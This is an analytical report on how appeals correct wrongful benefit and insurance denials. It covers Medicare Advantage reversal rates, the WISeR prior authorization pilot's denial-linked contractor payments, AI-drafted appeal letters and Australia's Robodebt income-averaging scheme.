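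Among people whose claims succeeded at the first decision, each extra month of waiting lowered the share who later had work by 0.39 percentage points, or about 4%, and lowered yearly earnings by $126. The effect on employment was still there six years after they applied. Applicants have a strong reason not to work while they wait, because a job could undermine their claim, and the researchers think their skills may decline in the meantime. Employers may also be wary of people who have been out of work for long.

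Back pay didn't prevent this. The program backdates benefits by up to 17 months, so applicants with slow examiners eventually received nearly the same money as others. Autor and colleagues also found no significant effect from delays within the first five months after a disability starts, which supports the explanation. Benefits can't begin during those months, so a delay then shouldn't change how long anyone stays out of work.

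Appeals made the wait much longer, adding more than 15 months on average for applicants who were initially refused. Across all applicants, each month of waiting lowered later employment by 0.31 percentage points in the short run. If the effect grows in proportion to the wait, 15 months would lower employment by nearly 5 percentage points. This is an extrapolation, since the study relied on differences in waiting time of about two months between examiners. The effect also shrank over time for applicants as a whole. The study measured employment, not health or hardship, so its results can't be applied directly to a parent without child benefit or a patient without a wheelchair.

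The evidence on health is less certain. Powell and colleagues (2026), in *SSDI Beneficiaries Had Elevated Mortality During The 2-Year Waiting Period For Medicare*, found that people who had won disability benefits died at an elevated rate during the two years that most of them must wait for Medicare. But these people were already seriously ill or disabled, and the study is descriptive, so it doesn't show how many would have lived if their coverage had started sooner.

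The disability study also supports the case for fast decisions, because every applicant waits for a first decision. If software shortened that wait by a month for each of 1,000 applicants, it would save 1,000 months in total. Wrongly refusing 67 more people would cancel that saving if each then spent 15 months on an appeal. This calculation leaves out people who are wrongly refused and never appeal.

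## Who appeals and what reversal rates show

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the prior authorization denials that people appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Because people appealed only 11.5% of denials, this reversal rate doesn't establish that most denials are wrong or that the appeals process works.

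### From a reversal rate to a range

The formula given earlier for wrongful denials left standing begins with the number of valid claims, which insurers don't report. Medicare Advantage insurers do have to report how many requests they deny, so it is easier to start there:

wrongful denials left standing = D × w × (1 − a × r)

Here D is the number of denials, w is the share that are wrongful, and a and r are still the appeal and success rates for wrongful denials.

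The insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%). About a quarter of these denials were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 denials, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of those in full or in part. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so the number of wrongful denials depends mainly on how many of these unappealed denials were wrong.

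If none of them were, and every reversal corrected a real mistake, then 9% of all denials were wrongful. Appeals caught every one, and none are left standing. If the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, then 81% of all denials were wrongful and 2.9 million of them are still standing. KFF's figures are consistent with both. (Both calculations treat the 90,000 or so denials that insurers upheld on appeal as correct.)

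People have more reason to appeal when they or their doctors think the insurer is wrong, so appealed denials probably include more mistakes than the rest, and 81% is probably too high for denials overall. But some people give up or don't know they can appeal, so the 3.6 million unchallenged denials very likely included some mistakes.

Accounting for missing documents could lower both figures. As KFF points out, a doctor may leave out a record that the insurer needs. If the doctor then sends it with the appeal, the insurer reverses a denial that was reasonable on the original file. If half of the 2024 reversals happened this way, the range would fall from 9–81% to about 5–40%. These patients may have needed the treatment all along, but a more careful reading of the original file would not have helped them.

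The 90% error rate that patients allege for nH Predict is a reversal rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 requests and denies 1,000. People appeal 100 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 90. The reversal rate is 90%. But the insurer has reversed only 9% of its denials and 0.9% of its decisions. Its true error rate could be much higher than either figure, since nobody has checked the other 900 denials. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how accurately nH Predict predicts a patient's stay.

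Comparing insurers by their denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth received 1.0, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

### What physicians found in the files

The best way to narrow the range is to check a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and kept the 247 eligible ones. Experts in Medicare's rules checked each case, and physicians read the medical records when the question was whether the patient needed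 the treatment.

The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The physicians found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane, and Medicare's rule on walkers had no such limit.

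The 13.3% figure could be too low, because the reviewers counted a treatment as medically necessary only if three physicians agreed, while one physician's opinion was enough to uphold a denial. It could also be too high, because Medicare officials might have accepted some of the denials that the reviewers counted as mistakes. Some insurers had applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the officials said they allowed extra criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's rules.

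Of the 1,631 wrongful denials that the review projected for that week, insurers had reversed only 343 (21%) within three months. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed had ended in approval. For people with a valid claim, r was therefore close to 100%, and most mistakes went uncorrected because so few people appealed.

People with valid claims did appeal more often than others. Most of the 343 reversals followed an appeal, so the appeal rate for wrongful denials was probably not far below 21%, while KFF puts the rate for all denials in 2019 at 7.5%. (The 21% comes from a small sample, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.)

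Many reversals may not have corrected a mistake. In 2018, insurers reversed about 5.7% of prior authorization denials on appeal. In the week that the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed, 2.8% of denials were both wrong based on the original file and later reversed. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about half of reversals corrected a wrongful denial, although the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all. In the other cases, the appeal may have supplied new evidence, or the insurer may have given in.

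If 13.3% of denials were wrongful in 2024, as in 2019, insurers wrongly denied about 545,000 requests that year. About 165,000 of those denials would remain if every reversal corrected a wrongful one, and about 430,000 would remain if insurers again corrected only 21%. This range is much narrower than zero to 2.9 million, but it assumes that the error rate has stayed the same since 2019. Insurers now deny a larger share of requests, which could have raised or lowered the error rate. Since 2024, a federal rule has also required them to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which should have lowered it.

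### Reversals for care after hospital

In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay. They covered 19 insurers in June 2024, which together enrolled 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The figures for skilled nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Those for the other facilities come from *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the reversal rate.

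| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers reversed a fairly similar share of all denials for each type of facility, although the reversal rate on appeal alone makes nursing-facility denials look by far the least reliable. Because insurers denied so many requests for long-term hospitals, they reversed about 84 denials per 1,000 requests there, compared with about 20 for nursing facilities.

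A low reversal rate doesn't prove that the first decisions were accurate, because the insurer may be just as strict or make the same mistake on appeal. For inpatient rehabilitation, reversal rates ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Differences in patients or paperwork may explain some of that gap, but it is wide enough that regulators should examine how insurers decide these appeals.

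naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

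These figures don't show which denials involved software. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization more than a year before the month under review. naviHealth's reversal rate of 97% is also only slightly above the 95% for all nursing-facility denials, so whatever made it high probably wasn't unique to naviHealth.

Insurers may also reverse denials to avoid outside review. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there would hurt the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to grant nearly all of them. That would cost the insurer more for long-term hospital stays, for which traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 each in 2023, than for nursing-facility stays, for which it paid $16,000. This could be one reason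 insurers reverse so many more nursing-facility denials, although the reports don't test it.

Patients lose time even when the insurer reverses a denial. The initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many patients have to pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### Reversal rates where people make the decisions

Reversal rates were high before the recent growth of AI in health insurance. From 2014 to 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

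Reversals are also common in Social Security disability claims, which human examiners decide. In recent years, judges have awarded benefits in roughly half of the appeals they decided. But the examiner may have been right at the time, because a judge may hear the case more than a year later, with new medical evidence and a claimant whose health has worsened.

In traditional Medicare, 28.7% of prior authorization appeals succeeded in 2022. The rate was 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services and 63.9% for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs. People appealed just 1.5% of the equipment denials, so the high success rate may mean that only those with the strongest cases appealed.

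Comparing reversal rates therefore can't show whether software or people make more mistakes. A fair test would randomly assign similar requests to each, then have independent experts check a sample of all the denials.

### Why let people choose whether to appeal?

Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If they decide whether to appeal, a higher tribunal can use that knowledge and spend its time on the cases most likely to contain mistakes. So it can make sense for agencies and insurers to rely on appeals rather than recheck every denial or put the money into better first decisions.

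Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrongful, and a thorough second review costs $100. Reviewing every denial would cost $100,000, or about $770 for each mistake corrected. If everyone wrongly denied appealed and nobody else did, the reviews would cost $13,000, or $100 for each mistake.

Whether people sort themselves this well depends on the cost of appealing. Someone who weighs the costs and benefits will appeal if

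p × B > c

where p is the chance of winning as that person sees it, B is the value of winning, and c is the cost of appealing in money, time and stress. Suppose a treatment is worth $1,000 to each patient. Patients with a wrongful denial have an 80% chance of winning, while those with a correct denial have a 10% chance. If appealing costs $300, only the wrongly denied will do it. At $50 everyone will appeal, and at $900 nobody will.

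This sorting can fail even when an appeal takes a moderate amount of money or time. A wrongly denied patient who thinks the chance of winning is 20% won't spend $300 on an appeal. And a $112 walker may not be worth a few hours on the phone.

Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's assumption that judges would decide an appeal only on what happened at trial, without inferring anything from the fact that someone had appealed. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think this undermined the theory. But the issue matters for insurance because, if only people with wrongful denials appealed, a reviewer could grant every appeal without reading it. Once people learned this, those who had been correctly denied would start appealing too.

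Patients appeal only 18% of denied nursing-facility admissions, but insurers grant 95% of those appeals. Many more patients would probably appeal if they knew these odds and could do so easily. The low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the other 82% of denials were correct.

Appeals might also improve first decisions. Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006) that decision-makers take more care when a bad decision is likely to lead to an appeal. But the threat of an appeal is weak if nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged and a reversal costs the insurer little beyond the treatment it should have covered. A reviewer who expects an appeal to catch any mistake might even take less care.

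### Who appeals, and who wins

*How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, reports that about half of those whose household had received a denial said they had challenged it. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage was much lower, at 11.5%. In plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board*. Part of the gap probably arises because people remember the denials that mattered to them and may count a phone call as a challenge, while insurers' records include small denials that the patient may never have noticed.

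Many people who didn't appeal thought it would make no difference. Others doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact. These reasons have little to do with whether the denial was correct.

*Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), a survey of 1,340 US adults with 110 further interviews, found that less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000. People who underestimated how often patients win were also less likely to appeal, which is consistent with the formula above.

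Lower-income patients also have claims denied more often. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* reports that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive-care claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% of those from households earning $100,000 or more. Even if both groups appealed the same share of their denials, the lower-income group would still have about twice as many unchallenged denials per claim.

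Sicker people have the most to gain from treatment but may have less energy for paperwork. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, people in worse health were significantly less likely to win their appeals, as were Black patients on Medicaid. The survey didn't check whether the original denials were correct, so it can't show how much of these gaps came from unfair decisions.

UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) describes a study of 51,299 denied private insurance claims from 2017 to 2019. Patients from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups, or their healthcare providers, were generally less likely to contest a denial, but more likely to win when they did. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only the most obvious mistakes. If so, their higher success rate is a sign that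 people with good but less obvious cases are giving up. Low-income patients contested fewer denials and won less often.

That study's data didn't show whether the patient or the provider had contested each denial, which matters because a hospital has billing staff and a financial reason to persist. The inspector general's 2022 review allows a rough comparison because it covered both denials of prior authorization and refusals to pay providers for care already given. Insurers reversed about 35% of the wrongful payment denials within three months, compared with 21% of the wrongful prior authorization denials. Providers' greater resources may explain the difference, but the samples were small, and a payment dispute is often about a billing error that is easy to prove.

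In care after hospital, people appeal denials of long-term hospital stays twice as often as denials of nursing-facility stays, and the larger sum at stake can explain at most part of the difference. Using traditional Medicare's average payments, the expected value of an appeal is about $15,500 for a long-term hospital stay (a 36% chance of success times $43,000) and about $15,200 for a nursing-facility stay (95% times $16,000). These figures give another reason to doubt that people know their chances of winning, though the price of a stay is only a rough guide to its value to a patient.

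Shavell's theory therefore holds only in part. In 2019, people with wrongful denials appeared to appeal at a higher rate than others, but most of them didn't appeal. Income, health and knowledge of the process also influenced who appealed, so a successful appeals process can still miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

### Appeals drafted by AI

AI can make appealing easier by finding the relevant rule, organising the medical evidence and writing the letter. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that denies an MRI because the patient has not had an X-ray first. If a California regulator has already overturned such a denial, an AI model could reuse the regulator's reasoning in a new appeal. In the inspector general's 2022 sample, an insurer reversed a denial of this kind on appeal. The patient was a 69-year-old whose hand was still painful and weak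 five months after a fall.

AI models already write strong prior authorization letters. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. Each model averaged above 97%, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 11.98 out of 12, mainly because it better anticipated insurers' rules about trying other treatments first. All three models needed outside data for six kinds of administrative content.

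These letters requested approval rather than appealing denials, and the study didn't measure whether they led insurers to approve more treatment. Better requests could still prevent some denials caused by missing information, which would help patients more than winning an appeal weeks later.

A good appeal letter has less effect if it is barely read, and *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which proposes using AI to draft appeals, notes that some reviewers give letters minimal consideration. The letter may also address the wrong issue if the denial notice is vague. An AI tool could write Ana a persuasive account of her multiple sclerosis but miss the old walking test, because her notice doesn't mention it. The tool would help her more by advising her to ask the insurer for her file.

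If appealing becomes easier, more people whose denials were correct will also appeal. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 denials are wrongful. At first, 27 of the wrongly denied people and 88 of the correctly denied people appeal, and only the 27 win. A free AI tool then raises these numbers to 78 and 348, and again only the wrongly denied people win. Appeals now correct nearly three times as many mistakes, but the reversal rate falls from 23% to 18%. Anyone who judged the system by that rate would think it was finding fewer mistakes.

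The number of appeals also rises from 115 to 426. If the insurer hires no more reviewers, each appeal will get about a quarter as much time as before, and some of the 78 may lose as a result. The insurer could use AI to sort the appeals, but a model trained on past decisions might reject the same valid claims again.

AI-drafted letters won't help people who don't know they can appeal. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* also proposes training models to predict which denials conflict with law or policy, so that regulators can audit insurers' decisions. A regulator could run such a model on denials that nobody appealed and have people check the ones it flags.

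## Contractors paid from denied care in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026, six technology companies have reviewed treatment requests for traditional Medicare under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The pilot pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request, so they, like insurers, can benefit financially when nobody challenges a denial.

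Traditional Medicare had rarely made doctors ask for approval before treating patients. In the 2023 fiscal year, its prior authorization programs reviewed 3.1 million claims, less than 1% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service. WISeR extended prior authorization to 13 more kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Each state has one contractor, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

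### A request, step by step

A doctor who wants to give a patient a steroid injection sends the medical records to the state's contractor, either directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. Virtix Health, Washington's contractor, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that it first checks the doctor's credentials and whether the procedure is eligible, then compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR doesn't change.

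The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A clinician must review every denial, so Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, calls the pilot "AI-assisted". The term is accurate but doesn't show how much the clinician's review adds. Trained staff often accept wrong suggestions from software, and these clinicians review requests for a company that can earn money from a denial.

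The contractor should normally decide within three days, or two if the case is urgent. If it denies the request, the doctor can add evidence and resubmit the request as many times as necessary. With each resubmission, the doctor can ask for what CMS calls a peer-to-peer review, a discussion of the case with one of the contractor's clinicians. Resubmitting could quickly fix a denial caused by a missing scan, but the same contractor makes the new decision.

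An independent review is harder to get. Medicare lets people appeal a denied claim, but the law firm DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that there is no claim until the doctor has provided the treatment. The doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, then give the injection and bill Medicare. The doctor or patient can appeal only after the claims processor refuses the bill. Ana could appeal to her private insurer before she had a wheelchair, but a WISeR patient in her position would need someone to risk the cost of the treatment first. A patient who can't take that risk would have no denied claim to appeal.

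Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient immediately. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the patient avoids the wait but the doctor may not get paid. Doctors in the six states must use one of these two routes. If the contractor refuses the main procedure, Medicare also refuses to pay for certain related services, which increases the financial risk of treating first.

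### What a denial is worth to the contractor

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor's payment for a denied request starts with the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, the contractor's percentage and an adjustment for quality. The contractor earns nothing for an approval, and it loses its payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits successfully or an appeal overturns it. A denial still counts as a saving if the patient gives up. According to the application document quoted in PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, CMS based the savings on requests that "did not result in a paid claim".

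The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says contractors can get as much as 20% of the savings, as Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reported. Suppose the share is 15%, the service costs $1,000, and people appeal and win as often as they do in Medicare Advantage (11.5% of denials appealed, 80.7% of those reversed). The expected payment for a denial is then

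$1,000 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.115 × 0.807) ≈ $136

The expected payment for an approval is zero. The $136 figure leaves out CMS's discount, the quality adjustment and the cost of paying a clinician to review the case. It also uses appeal rates from a system in which patients can appeal before treatment. If fewer people appeal in WISeR because they must get the treatment before they can appeal, the figure will be closer to $150.

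The most important omission is resubmission. Suppose each resubmission costs the contractor $50 to review, and every wrongly denied doctor who resubmits is approved on the first try. The contractor then gains an average of about $43 per wrongful denial if half of those doctors resubmit, but loses about $13 if 80% do. CMS itself argues that contractors have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they pay for every extra review but can earn only one payment per patient for each service.

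The argument works best when doctors persist. A correct denial should survive any number of resubmissions, so the payment formula does reward correct denials more than wrongful ones. But in a doubtful case, a contractor that expects the doctor to give up will earn more by denying the request. It would also earn more by learning which doctors give up. (There is no evidence that any WISeR contractor has tried to do this.)

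CMS also audits decisions and cuts a contractor's pay if its quality score is low. The cut is only 5 to 10%, according to a guide in the records EFF obtained. A contractor could make up for a 10% cut by issuing about 11% more denials that earn a payment. CMS has stronger penalties, including withholding payments and removing a contractor from the pilot. Removal would cost a contractor far more than 10%, but the threat of it deters wrongful denials only if auditors can find the ones nobody has challenged.

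Medicare's regular claims processors don't earn more by denying care, because the government pays them for the cost of their reviews. Medicare has paid reviewers by results before, and DLA Piper says those contingency-fee audits caused denials and a large backlog of appeals.

### Late decisions and blank letters

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them. Contractors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved.

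A denial rate above 50% doesn't prove that Virtix was wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and many early requests may have lacked the right documents. If the totals count resubmissions separately, one patient could also account for several denials. But in March, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the pilot's rules.

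That letter was among more than 800 further pages that EFF released in October, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. CMS had written to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports what it told them:

| Contractor | What CMS wrote |
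|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter (Arizona) | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline, so it had to submit a corrective plan or lose payments |

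Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Even so, missing and blank letters weaken the safeguard that CMS relies on most. Doctors have to guess what evidence to send, as the Idaho families with unexplained budget cuts did. If they give up, the contractor keeps its payment.

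The Ohio records show that a review system can delay care without denying any of it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Those approvals would have earned it nothing. Despite the plan for automatic approvals, Ohio doctors complained in March of long waits, and one had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on the Medicare claim.

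As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. They also cover only the first three months, when a rushed new system is likely to be at its worst.

### Waiting times in Washington

In April 2026, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals about the pilot. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. The University of Washington's hospitals separately reported that they waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a response, and that almost 100 of their patients were waiting for steroid injections.

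Cantwell's report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Virtix denied his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. He tried to pay for it himself, but his provider wouldn't let him while it was challenging the denial. The challenge was presumably a resubmission, since he hadn't yet had the injection, though the report calls it an appeal. Virtix would earn nothing from the denial under the payment rules, but Edgerly spent weeks in severe pain and cancelled an anniversary cruise.

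Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals have a financial interest in ending it. The report omits how many patients the survey covered and how the hospitals measured their waits. It is also inconsistent about whether four to eight weeks is the time to get approval or the time to complete the procedure. The second meaning fits the university's figures better, because adding 15 to 20 days to the old two-week wait gives a total of just over four to nearly five weeks.

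The survey also doesn't show how much of the delay came from AI. Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request check its progress, so a request could stall while that employee was on holiday. The survey is reasonable evidence that Washington patients waited longer in the pilot's first months, but it can't show how many denials were wrongful.

### Medicare's case for the pilot

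CMS first defends the pilot by pointing to the treatments it chose. Medicare already had published coverage rules for all of them, and the pilot excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. One of the chosen treatments is keyhole surgery to clean out an arthritic knee. An unnecessary operation can cause bleeding, infection and pain, so wrongly approving one can harm the patient as well as waste money.

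CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites research in which Medicare Advantage members received 9.2% fewer such services than people in traditional Medicare, and suggests that prior authorization was probably one of the main reasons.

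CMS's best evidence comes from an earlier program that required prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. Evaluators found no adverse effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though Medicare refused some of the rides. These findings are good evidence that prior authorization can safely reduce some care, but weaker evidence for WISeR's payment formula, because Medicare's regular claims processors run the older prior authorization programs and don't earn a share of what they deny.

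The payment formula could still benefit patients with clear cases. A contractor earns nothing from an approval, so it has a strong incentive to spend as little as possible on each one, and an instant automatic approval costs the least. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.

Some of this defence would no longer apply if CMS added all the services it has considered for the pilot. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage rules as possible additions. Waiting even a few days for some of these could be dangerous.

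### Why lower use doesn't reveal wrongful denials

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a national database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those elsewhere, before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections and about 20% fewer of the other targeted services than trends elsewhere would predict, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

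Neprash and Barnett also checked services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. Use of these services didn't change significantly, which suggests that the pilot caused most of the drop in the services it did include. But use of the excluded services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% in other states (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). If that gap wasn't due to chance, something besides WISeR explains part of the drop in the included services.

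The reduction also shrank over time, from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second for steroid injections, and from 21% to 18% for the other services. Neprash and Barnett suggest that doctors may have learned the requirements, or that the contractors' early problems may have eased.

Delay may also have contributed to the first-quarter drop. If every patient waited an extra two weeks, about 15% of the procedures due in a 13-week quarter would move into the next one, so use would fall in the first quarter even if everyone was eventually treated. The delay would not reduce use in the second quarter unless waits kept growing, so the second-quarter drops of 9% and 18% are better evidence that some treatments never happened.

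But even a lasting drop doesn't show whether contractors denied the right requests. Suppose doctors in one state would normally give 1,000 injections a month and now give 850. The same drop could occur if the contractor refused 150 requests that broke Medicare's rules, if it refused 150 valid ones, or if it refused none and doctors decided that 150 injections weren't worth the paperwork.

Wrongful denials could also be common without reducing use. If the contractor wrongly denied 300 requests and later approved them all on resubmission, the state would still record 1,000 injections, some of them weeks late. Edgerly's injection would count as normal use. The fading effect could therefore mean that contractors had become more accurate, or that doctors had become better at getting the same mistakes reversed.

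Barnett sees the fading of the initial drop in services as a sign that doctors are adapting quickly. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), he asks whether the extra work is justified if the pilot does little to change who gets care.

Separate results for Ohio could help show whether paperwork and delay alone reduced care, at least for the period when Innovaccer approved every request, because denials could not have caused any drop in care there. To estimate wrongful denials, CMS would need independent physicians to review a random sample of denied files, as the inspector general's reviewers did for Medicare Advantage. That review would still miss patients whose doctors never sent a request.

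### Congress and the December deadline

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors. Under the procedure in GAO's decision, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), the claims processor approves or denies a claim based on the contractor's decision. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

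The pilot continued despite the finding. In July, the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans have also opposed the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

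The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to whatever replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and their House task force on health care costs has recommended ending the pilot. A repeal would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

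## Why appeals can leave a faulty system running

Ana's appeal got her a wheelchair but didn't change the software that had denied it. Nobody had ordered the insurer to change the software. An appeal decides what one person should get, and the reviewer usually has no power to change the rule that caused the mistake.

Fixing a faulty rule sooner can matter more than improving appeals. If a rule produced 1,000 wrongful decisions a month for 32 months and appeals corrected a tenth of them, 28,800 would remain uncorrected. If appeals corrected a fifth, 25,600 would remain. If appeals still corrected only a tenth but the rule was fixed after eight months, 7,200 would remain.

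Australia's Robodebt scheme kept averaging people's incomes for roughly 32 months after a tribunal member ruled that the method was unlawful.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer had paid over a longer period, often a full year. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes how the scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person appeared to have hidden income.

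Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first thirteen fortnights of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen, truthfully reporting no income while she claimed. Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 (a simplified version of the real test), the apparent overpayment is A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all. Robodebt also added a 10% "recovery fee", so she would be asked to repay about A$6,080 even though she owes nothing.

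Averaging also understated her pay in the months when she worked, but the two errors don't cancel out, because she claimed nothing in those months. The method is accurate for people who earn a steady wage all year, but not for casual workers, students and people who move in and out of jobs, who are the people likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

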